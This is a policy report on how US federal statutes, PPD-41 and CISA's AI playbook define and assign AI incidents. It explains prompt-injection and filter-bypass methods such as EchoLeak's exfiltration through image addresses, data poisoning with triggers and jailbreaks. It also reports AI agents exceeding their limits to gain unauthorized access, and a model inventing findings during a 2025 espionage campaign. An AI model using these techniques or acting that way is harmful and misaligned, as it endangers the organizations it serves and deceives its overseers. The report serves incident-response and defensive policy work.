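# Defining an AI Incident for US Federal Response

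## What counts as an incident in federal response, and why AI raised the question

Broadly, an AI incident is any event in which an AI system is attacked, is used to cause harm, acts outside its instructions or fails in a harmful way. No single federal definition covers all of these events. The US government handles problems in computer systems through a few statutes, a presidential directive and several agencies. Congress and successive presidents designed most of this framework to deal with human intruders. How well an AI incident fits the framework affects whether the victim gets federal help, which agency provides it, what the victim must report and what agencies may share with others.

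Suppose a regional grid operator's dispatchers rely on an AI tool for instructions on routing power, and the tool wrongly tells them to disconnect a healthy transmission line, blacking out part of a city. The instruction would look the same to the control room whatever caused it, but the response would depend on the cause. If an intruder had tampered with the tool's data, the FBI would look for the intruder, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency within the Department of Homeland Security, would offer to help the operator secure its systems. If an employee with a valid password had misused the tool, investigators might still come, but the operator's own rules on acceptable use would matter as much as its firewalls. If the tool had simply misread an unusual weather pattern, there would be no culprit to find. The Department of Energy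 and the grid regulators would deal with the blackout, but it is much less clear which federal agency, if any, would deal with the AI.

### The confidentiality, integrity and availability test

Federal definitions of a cybersecurity incident start from a standard information security test. An occurrence may be an incident if it endangers any one of confidentiality, integrity, or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means that people who need the information, or the system that holds it, can get to it in time.

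In the grid case, the intruder could breach confidentiality by copying the network maps stored in the tool, integrity by altering the sensor readings that feed it, or availability by flooding it with requests until it stops answering. The misread weather pattern is harder to classify. Nobody copied or altered anything, and the tool was running the whole time. Its output was inaccurate, but calling that a loss of integrity stretches a word that normally refers to improper modification. The blackout made electricity unavailable, but the test concerns the availability of information.

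### The two statutory definitions

Congress has defined "incident" twice. The older definition, at 44 U.S.C. 3552, comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs how federal agencies protect their own information. Under it, an occurrence is an incident if it happens "without lawful authority" and "actually or imminently jeopardizes" either information or the system that handles it, by threatening confidentiality, integrity or availability. An occurrence also counts if it is a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), now the main incident-response guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's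 standards laboratory, reproduces this definition.

The newer definition, at 6 U.S.C. 650, is part of the Homeland Security Act, which gives CISA most of its powers. Congress put it there in December 2022, when it gathered definitions scattered through the act into one place. The newer definition repeats the first part of the older one in nearly the same words but has no equivalent of the second.

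The difference between the FISMA and Homeland Security Act definitions affects which misuses of AI count as incidents. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, is a federal agency. If an employee there broke the agency's security policy by using an AI tool, FISMA would count that as an incident even if no data leaked and no system went down. The same conduct at a private utility would fall outside the Homeland Security Act definition. Even for federal agencies, though, FISMA's coverage of policy violations has less practical effect than its wording suggests. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian agencies must report an incident within one hour if it may have compromised confidentiality, integrity or availability, but reporting an event that affected none of the three is optional.

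Much of the difficulty with AI comes from the phrase "without lawful authority", which appears in both statutes. The phrase easily covers an intruder, but it is hard to apply to a malfunction, because the operator bought, installed and switched on the tool and so gave it permission to run. A lawyer could reply that the operator never authorized the particular harmful action, and this argument has some merit when an AI system deletes files it was not supposed to touch. Neither statute resolves the question. The second part of FISMA's definition gives federal agencies an easier route, because it does not specify who or what must commit the violation. An AI system that breaches an agency's security policy may well produce an incident even if there is no attacker.

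Practice leans the other way. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the FISMA definition with seven examples, among them ransomware, phishing and an intrusion that shuts down industrial equipment, and every one of the seven has an attacker in it. Their guide dates from April 2025. The FISMA wording was still current in October 2026, when it appeared as the established definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train and test AI agents. (NSA is the National Security Agency.)

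### Events, vulnerabilities and near-misses

"Incident" is a narrower term than "event" or "adverse event." Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt, a software update, or an application answering a request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence from any cause, including natural disasters and power failures. Their guide covers only adverse *cybersecurity* events, and analysts often need to investigate further to determine whether one is an incident.

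A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of an incident. For incidents in which AI agents overstep their limits, NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The agencies consider near-misses worth recording because they can expose gaps in an organization's controls.

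In the grid case, every instruction the tool issues is an event. If the tool accepts sensor readings without checking their source, that is a vulnerability, which may have existed for years. If the tool issues a wrong instruction and a dispatcher refuses to carry it out, that is a near-miss. Some near-misses are also incidents in law, because both statutes cover occurrences that "imminently" jeopardize a system. An intruder caught a minute before doing damage has already caused a legal incident, though an engineer might log it as a near-miss.

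### AI systems and AI agents

Neither definition of "incident" mentions AI. Both are based on information and information systems, and an AI tool running on a utility's servers is part of an information system like any other software. The definition of AI becomes important only once officials write separate rules for it.

The usual federal definition of an AI system, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is broad enough to cover both a simple program that forecasts electricity demand and the most capable chatbot.

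AI agents are a narrower group, which NIST, NSA and CISA describe as systems that can interact with an environment, take in information and act on their own toward a specified goal. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model, which produces text or other content, and software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. It may also contain several sub-agents and a program that coordinates them. If the grid operator's tool only advises the dispatchers, it is an AI system but hardly an agent. It becomes an agent if it can open the breakers itself, and then the alert dispatcher who turned an incident into a near-miss may no longer have a chance to intervene.

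In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, President Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. Official documents since then use SI for all AI, including ordinary software. This report uses "AI" except in official names and terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order covers only non-statutory documents and takes its definition of SI from 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so the legal scope has not changed. It could still change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Giella, writing on December 6, still gave the existing statutory wording.

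### Who responds under Directive 41

The division of labor among federal agencies goes back to Presidential Policy Directive 41, published as the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Federal agencies that respond to a cyber incident work along three lines at the same time:

- **Threat response** is the investigation: collecting evidence, attributing the attack, linking it to other cases and finding ways to disrupt the attacker. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI and a joint task force that the FBI hosts.
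- **Asset response** is technical help for the victim: protecting systems, closing vulnerabilities, limiting damage and working out who else is at risk, including from effects that cascade through a sector or region. The Department of Homeland Security leads, today through CISA.
- **Intelligence support** means building a shared picture of the threat and spotting gaps in what the government knows. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

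These lead roles formally apply to "significant" cyber incidents, those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national interests or the public. CISA scores severity on a separate scale. When the victim is a federal agency, it also manages the effects on its own operations. When the victim is private, the agency responsible for its sector (the Department of Energy for the grid) coordinates the government's understanding of the business impact. The first agency to hear of an incident must quickly alert the others. In Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, Homeland Security and FBI officials compared a cyber incident to an arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the police.

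The directive defines a cyber incident more broadly than either statute, in ways that bear directly on AI. Its definition omits "without lawful authority", extends to physical infrastructure that computers control, and may even include a vulnerability on its own. Read literally, it could cover the grid tool that misread the weather, as an event on a computer network that endangered the availability of computer-controlled infrastructure. The directive's opening lines also list malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks. But its guiding principles refer to "malicious cyber activity", and threat response has no role in a malfunction. In the officials' analogy, a malfunction is a fire without an arsonist. Such a fire still needs firefighters, which is a reason to think that asset response could extend to AI failures without much redesign.

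The directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. No repeal has been made public, and CISA officials used it as their starting point in December 2024 when they drafted an update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024). Some of the offices it names have changed. Congress created CISA in 2018, and the agency took over the work of the Homeland Security center named in the directive. The intelligence office announced in August 2025 that it would fold its cyber threat center, also named in the directive, into other parts of the organization. An agency may also lack the capacity to carry out its assigned role. CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that the agency's latest strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it can do.

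The FBI's role grows when criminals use AI as a tool. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. The FBI followed in September with a cyber strategy that addresses hackers who use AI (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

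Neither NSA nor NIST leads any of the three lines. NSA gathers foreign intelligence, helps protect the government's most sensitive systems and publishes defensive advice. In a September 2026 release, it warned that attackers were using AI to automate intrusions from start to finish (NSA, 2026). NIST writes the standards and guides that responders use, which are voluntary for private organizations, but it doesn't send staff to incidents. It still has considerable influence over what counts as an incident because other agencies copy its vocabulary into their own rules.

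### How AI became a separate question

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, working with CISA, published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The guidelines divide AI risk into three categories:

- **Attacks using AI**, in which AI helps someone to plan, enhance or scale up a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure.
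- **Attacks targeting AI systems** that support infrastructure, such as manipulating a model or interrupting its service.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation**, in which flaws in how people planned, built, ran or maintained an AI tool lead to malfunctions or other unintended consequences.

This list was meant for planning, and nobody has to use it to classify an incident. The guidelines were always voluntary, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for them. The division is useful because it covers failures as well as attacks, and the two statutes mostly leave failures out. It handles the grid case fairly well, since the intruder's tampering is an attack on an AI system and the misread weather is a failure of design. The employee with the valid password is harder to place, and an intruder who used one AI system to attack another would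 belong in two categories.

One reason to treat AI differently from other software in incident response is that an AI system can cause an incident as well as be the target of one. When NIST invited people to a workshop on AI incidents in the spring of 2026, it described "a new class of incidents" in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". Another reason is that the usual way of containing an incident may not work. Responders normally work out what a system did and why, then isolate the affected part. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, argues in *AI-IRS* that existing frameworks, with NIST's guide as the example, do not cope well with AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behavior nobody can control. Responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may end up shutting down everything, which for a grid operator could be worse than the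 original fault.

The Trump administration took up the matter in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan has a short passage on incident response, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation. Its concern is that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized", and its remedy is to write AI into existing incident-response doctrine for both government and business. The tasks went to three sets of agencies:

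- NIST, including its center for AI standards, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks, best practices and the equipment of response teams take account of AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a team carries to a victim's site.
- CISA's playbooks for incidents and vulnerabilities in federal agencies were to cover AI systems. They were also to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and others as appropriate.
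- The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office were to encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

The plan does not define an AI incident. Its stated concern is systems that fail, but most of its remedies rely on cybersecurity doctrine, whose definitions fit attacks. NIST staff had to face this mismatch as soon as they started work. At the workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed handling attacks on AI separately from harm through misuse or malfunction, and using CISA's working definition for the attacks. They asked the audience whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different.

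More than 400 people took part. The joint guidance on AI agents followed in October, and in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the discussions. NIST said the remaining tasks included updating its main incident-response guide and clarifying who is responsible for what among companies that develop, deploy or use AI models. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the guide still had the 2014 definition and its seven attackers.

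## Attacks on AI systems

CISA defined attacks on AI in its January 2025 *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the arm of CISA that plans with private companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The playbook is voluntary, and much of it covers what companies should share with CISA and the legal protections they get for sharing. Its definition has wider influence because NIST staff proposed using it to cover attacks in their own work on AI incidents.

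### The playbook's definition

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system "without lawful authority". The definition also covers "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system" and information stored on these systems. Most of the wording comes from the two statutes.

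As in the statutes, "actually or imminently" covers attacks that staff stop just in time, such as a tampered update caught before the AI tool installs it. The operator may still not be legally required to report such an attack, because the U.S. Code's mandatory reporting rules for infrastructure companies exclude an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a system or the information on it.

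"Without lawful authority" is as awkward here as in the statutes, but CISA's proposed rule for mandatory reports gives some idea of how the agency treats consent. According to a summary on JD Supra, the rule would exclude lawful government activity and harm that someone causes in good faith while testing a system at the owner's request. By the same logic, tricking the grid operator's AI tool would not be an incident if the operator had hired a security firm to do it, but it might be if a stranger typed the same prompts.

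CISA itself added the phrase about systems that AI enables or creates. CISA official Clayton Romans had explained the idea in June 2024, saying that an incident could endanger the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

The added phrase gives CISA little new legal reach. The Homeland Security Act definition already applies to any information system, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) includes industrial control systems among these. An attack on the computer that opens the grid's breakers was therefore an incident before anyone connected AI to it. The phrase changes how such an attack is labeled. If an attacker corrupts the AI tool to open the breakers, the damage to both systems belongs to one AI cybersecurity incident, which gives responders a reason to examine the two together.

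The drawback of the playbook's definition is its vagueness, since it sets no threshold for how much a system must depend on AI before AI "enables" it. Suppose a programmer used an AI assistant to write the utility's billing website, and a thief later logs in with a stolen password. Under a literal reading, the thief has jeopardized a system created by AI, although AI had nothing to do with the theft. A sensible responder would ignore that reading, but anyone counting AI incidents would have to decide whether to include such cases.

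### The exercises behind it

CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 participants talked through imagined emergencies. The June exercise brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. CISA's list of participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. They worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system, partly to agree on what an AI-related incident is. Romans spoke of "establishing the lexicon" with companies that were new to working with CISA.

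The later exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This was useful because the operators would have to recognize an incident. But discussing a scripted attack is an easy test of a definition, because the participants already know there is an attacker.

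### How attackers compromise AI systems

NIST (2025) maintains the main federal taxonomy of attacks on AI, which classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. Cisco summarizes the goals as breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy, with misuse as a fourth goal for generative AI. The categories overlap; for example, NIST's entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe identical attacks under different objectives (*Securing AI Systems*, 2025). Classifying attacks by method is more practical for incident response, because the method determines what evidence remains.

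**Prompt injection** exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can type a hostile instruction directly, or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. In the grid case, a contractor's maintenance report might contain invisible text saying that a healthy line is faulty. The attack breaches confidentiality if the model leaks data and integrity if it takes or recommends a wrong action. Responders would look for the planted text, the conversation log and a record of what the system did next. They may find no malware and no stolen password. The definition clearly covers an injection that leaks data or damages another system, and less clearly one that only produces a wrong answer. (NIST, NSA and CISA also deal with injected instructions in their definition of a control incident.)

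EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, is among the best documented examples. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem meant for a human reader, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image, in a format that another filter misses. The employee's browser then automatically fetches the image through a Microsoft Teams address that the security settings trust, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

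Security researchers found the Copilot flaw and showed that it could be exploited. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected, so it was a vulnerability with no known victim. If a criminal had used it first, the loss of confidentiality would have been obvious, even though Copilot was allowed to read every file involved.

In **data poisoning**, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. The model may then perform worse in general or misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The main loss is integrity, though a badly poisoned model may become unusable, which is a loss of availability. The only evidence may be a pattern of odd outputs and, if the developer kept old versions for comparison, altered records. The definition plainly applies if the attacker broke into the training database. It is harder to apply if the attacker posted false material on a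 public website and the developer's own software collected it, because nobody broke in and the posting may have been legal.

The simplest form of **model theft** is copying the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers set during training. This is a loss of confidentiality, and the definition clearly covers it. The evidence is familiar, such as unusual logins and large outbound transfers.

An attacker can **extract training data** without breaking in, by questioning a model until it reproduces something it memorized, such as a customer's details or, in the grid case, a confidential network map. This is again a loss of confidentiality. The query logs may show what happened, but each question can look innocent, and the clearest proof is an answer that matches a secret document. The definition should cover the disclosure of secrets, although a lawyer could dispute whether a model "stores"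 a document it can only reconstruct, and whether a person with a valid account lacked authority to ask.

**Supply-chain compromise** reaches the victim through a supplier's software, model or data. The U.S. Code defines it as an incident within a system's supply chain that an adversary can use against the system "at any point during the life cycle". The attack usually damages integrity first, and the attacker may then use the tampered component to steal data or shut down systems. Responders can check which version the victim installed, compare it with the genuine one and look for unexpected network connections.

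The compromised PyTorch dependency, one of the playbook's two case studies, was an attack of this kind. PyTorch is a free software library that developers use to build AI models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. For about five days, installers fetched the malicious package instead of the real component. It collected login names, access keys and other files from the developers' machines and sent them out. The definition clearly covers this attack because information left the machines without permission.

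**Compromise of the computing infrastructure** means an attack on the servers, chips or cloud accounts that train or run a model. An attacker might steal computing time, read the data or switch the system off. The most direct loss is availability, but an intruder with full control can also threaten confidentiality and integrity. The attack leaves the usual traces of an intrusion, such as logins, unfamiliar processes or unexpected cloud charges. Such an attack is also clearly covered, even if the attacker did not know that the servers ran AI.

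The playbook's other case study, on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, is close to this category. Clearview had protected its source code repository with a password, but a configuration error let anyone register an account. In 2020 a security researcher got in and found working credentials, copies of the company's apps and keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 videos. This was a loss of confidentiality, and an attacker with the same access might also have tampered with training data. It is harder to say whether the researcher acted without authority, because anyone could register and the researcher reported the flaw, but Clearview had not asked for a test.

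Both case studies look like ordinary security failures at organizations that happened to work on AI, and neither involved manipulating a model. They may be typical of real attacks. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, found relatively few documented incidents outside the research literature and found that attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable.

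*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks, in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. These shares reflect only the attacks people chose to record, and many others go unreported. Krawczyk and colleagues also argue that defenders need new indicators of compromise, which are signs that an attack has taken place, because existing ones do not capture risks specific to AI.

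### Manipulated outputs, jailbreaks and copied models

Suppose the hidden text in the maintenance report causes the tool to recommend disconnecting a healthy line. The attacker has not changed any files or permissions on the operator's systems. Whether the tool has lost its integrity depends on how integrity is defined. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines it as assurance that only authorized parties can modify the system, and by that definition the tool still has its integrity. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats integrity more broadly, so an attacker who crafts an input to force a specific output has breached the application's integrity.

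NIST's usage is closer to the broad view. In a presentation, NIST's Apostol Vassilev described integrity violations as threats that make generative AI systems untrustworthy. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further by considering whether an adversary's influence led the whole system to violate its operational objective, regardless of what happened to its files.

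The broad reading seems to fit the playbook better, because the playbook covers the integrity of the AI system as well as that of information. A grid tool that a stranger can steer has lost its integrity for the dispatchers who use it. FISMA offers some support for this reading, since its definition of integrity includes authenticity and the hidden text works by passing for a genuine instruction.

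The words "without lawful authority" should keep most wrong answers from counting as incidents, since nobody tampered with anything when the tool misread the weather. There is also much less to dispute when the output has consequences. If a dispatcher disconnects the line or the tool sends out a file, there is damage to another system or to information. It is less clear whether a manipulated answer that nobody acts on is an incident.

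The question of authority is more pressing for a **jailbreak**, in which a user gets a model to bypass its own restrictions, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The user has a valid account and may have paid for it. The U.S. Code excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The definition of an incident has no such exclusion, so this does not settle the matter, but it would be odd to call something an incident when it does not legally count as a threat. A customer who talks a public chatbot into writing something obscene has most likely only broken a contract.

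The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the same customer uses a jailbreak to get another customer's records, or to operate a tool reserved for administrators, the conduct is more than a terms-of-service violation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access under the main federal hacking statute when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive for using information they may lawfully access isn't enough. By analogy, a jailbreak would be action without lawful authority when it gives the user access to something the account does not allow. A jailbreak that only produces weapon instructions from general knowledge would not qualify, however dangerous the result.

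An agency employee who breaks the agency's rules by jailbreaking its chatbot could cause an incident under FISMA but not under the playbook, because FISMA's second test covers breaches of acceptable use policies. The Homeland Security Acquisition Regulations' *Definitions* repeat that test. NIST's fourth category, misuse, describes the conduct better than confidentiality, integrity or availability does.

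**Copying a model through its public interface** is harder still to classify. The copier sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If this works, the new model reproduces much of the original's ability, although the copier never saw the weights. The developer has lost something valuable it meant to keep private, which sounds like a loss of confidentiality, but each answer went to a customer entitled to receive it.

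Copying a model by querying it is probably not "theft" in law. Federal trade secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, though a contract may still forbid it. The exclusion for consumer terms of service may not help the copier, because large-scale access often runs under a business agreement. The case for calling it an incident is stronger if the copier used stolen credentials, or opened accounts under false names after the developer had blocked it. Without such facts, the copying looks more like a breach of contract than an AI cybersecurity incident. The evidence would be much the same in either case: large volumes of systematic queries, perhaps spread over many accounts.

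### Why AI safety is outside the playbook

The playbook leaves out AI safety, meaning the harm an AI system may do to people, property or the environment when nobody has attacked it. This makes sense for a document about working with CISA, which handles intrusions and vulnerabilities. A wider definition would bring in complaints about biased hiring tools and bad medical advice, which CISA has little ability to investigate. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that safety protects outsiders from the AI system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two kinds of report therefore need different contents, since a safety report starts from the harm and a security report needs more information about the attacker.

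Responders often have to act before they know the cause. In the grid case, it may take days to find out whether someone poisoned the tool or it misread the weather, and until then nobody can be sure that the playbook applies. An attack can also cause the kind of harm that the playbook excludes, as when the blackout reaches a hospital.

AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. These were security problems for the owners of those systems, regardless of how the developers classified them.

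European law has roughly the opposite gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but only when harm results, not whenever a system is compromised. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that flaws such as EchoLeak don't have to be reported under this rule unless they lead to such harm.

On balance, the narrow scope is reasonable for deciding what belongs in CISA's cybersecurity channels, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to report something. CISA could reduce this problem without changing the definition by inviting companies to report unexplained harmful behavior as a suspected incident, then reclassifying it if there turns out to be no attacker.

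### Describing an attack on an agent

Once an incident is recognized, the report must give responders enough information to act. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, argue that agents need different descriptions from other AI systems. An attack on an ordinary model may consist of one input and one output. An agent takes many steps, uses tools and may hand work to other agents, so the harmful action can come long after the hostile input. Sometimes every component works as designed and the weakness lies in how the components interact.

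They propose that a security incident report should cover:

- **The agent's path to the incident**, including its messages, reasoning text, the source of any outside data and everything it read from or wrote to memory.
- **Its autonomy and tools**, both as designed and as actually used. An agent that needed human approval on paper may have been running without it.
- **Identity and delegation**, meaning whose permissions the agent was using and which person or agent first gave it the task.
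- **The other agents involved**, with the messages between them and the protocols that coordinated them.

In the grid case, a conventional report might record that the tool's account opened a breaker at 2:14 p.m. with valid permissions, which would look like normal operation. The fuller report would show that at 2:10 the tool had read a contractor's document containing an instruction, and that nobody at the utility had asked for the breaker to open. Responders would need this evidence to determine whether an attack had occurred. It can disappear quickly, because manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want operators to save the full context in a form that nobody can alter undetected. They add that the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually.

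The proposal is preliminary. Its list of fields comes from expert opinion and has not been tested on real incidents, and it does not settle which fields should be mandatory. A complete record would be expensive to keep and full of trade secrets and personal data. Some attackers might strike a company to force it to file a revealing report, and a compromised agent with access to its own logs could falsify them. An agency adopting the scheme would probably do better to start with a few fields, such as the source of outside data, the tools used and the chain of delegation, and require companies to preserve the rest in case investigators need it.

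## AI used to carry out attacks

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool. The target can be any person or computer system, whether or not it uses AI.

The existing definitions of an incident work well for most of these attacks. If someone uses AI agents to break into the grid operator's network and open the breakers, the break-in endangers the operator's systems without lawful authority, just as it would if a person had typed every command. Some frauds are an exception. Suppose a criminal clones a supervisor's voice and phones a dispatcher to order the line disconnected. The city loses power, but the criminal has not broken into any information system, and neither statute clearly applies.

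With an ordinary break-in, the hard part is deciding whether to call it AI-enabled. The victim usually has to file the report, but is often in a poor position to know whether the attacker used AI.

### Where the evidence is

Between late September and early October 2026, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. The attackers had used Artex, an open-source program that directs AI agents through an intrusion with little human help. The institutions could hardly have known from their own records that Artex was involved. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the attackers' queries came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and that each looked like normal use of a service built to answer such queries. The security company CrowdStrike identified Artex from configuration files and session histories it recovered from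 the attackers' servers.

Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware, can leave even weaker evidence of AI use. In October 2025 the security company Volexity described a China-aligned group, UTA0388, that had sent up to 26 phishing emails within three days. Volexity was highly confident that the group used a language model, but no single piece of evidence proved it and the company relied on an accumulation of signs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Volexity as citing "nonsensical decisions" and the pace and variety of the campaigns. A careless but well-staffed group of humans might leave some of the same signs.

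The company that runs the model can see much more, including the attacker's instructions, the account they came from and sometimes the names of other targets. But it may not know whether an attack succeeded, because the damage happens on somebody else's computers.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account by an AI provider. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations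 "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved a few steps in advance, such as the first live attack on a system and the final removal of data. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

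Many security specialists were unimpressed, and The Stack collected complaints that Anthropic had published little that anyone could verify and no indicators of compromise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic competes with open models, though Meta had an opposing interest. The missing indicators matter more for incident response, because defenders can do little with a warning if they don't know what to look for.

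Academics interviewed in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* questioned the degree of automation. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" and doubted the 90 percent figure, partly because humans had to correct the model's errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely directed them.

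The percentage is hard to assess because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and a share of "work" could mean tasks, hours or commands. But classification does not depend much on the exact figure. Mitrokotsa accepts that the AI mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities and collected credentials while humans supervised the critical decisions, which is considerable autonomy even if the true share was half.

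Later events have made the basic account easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that attackers of every kind its investigators had studied, from state services to lone individuals, were now working in the same way. That evidence still comes from Anthropic, but by November CISA was seeing attacks run by AI agents in its own cases.

### Attacks on federal agencies, states and infrastructure

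CISA's November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covers programs such as Artex that use language models and AI agents to "automate stages of offensive cyber activities". By then, CISA had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving these programs in the United States. The victims included civilian federal agencies, critical infrastructure organizations, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

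CISA gave no figures, named no victims and did not describe the damage. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The article lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but does not attribute each to AI. Incident-response firms told Reuters that over the previous month they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches than a year earlier. That increase would fit a surge driven by AI, but it doesn't show how many of the breaches involved AI.

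CISA assesses that AI hacking frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organizations and try a wider variety of routes, but don't change their tactics or the vulnerabilities they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. Canadian officials have dealt with cases in which attackers went from selecting a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The FBI, quoted by Greig, says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

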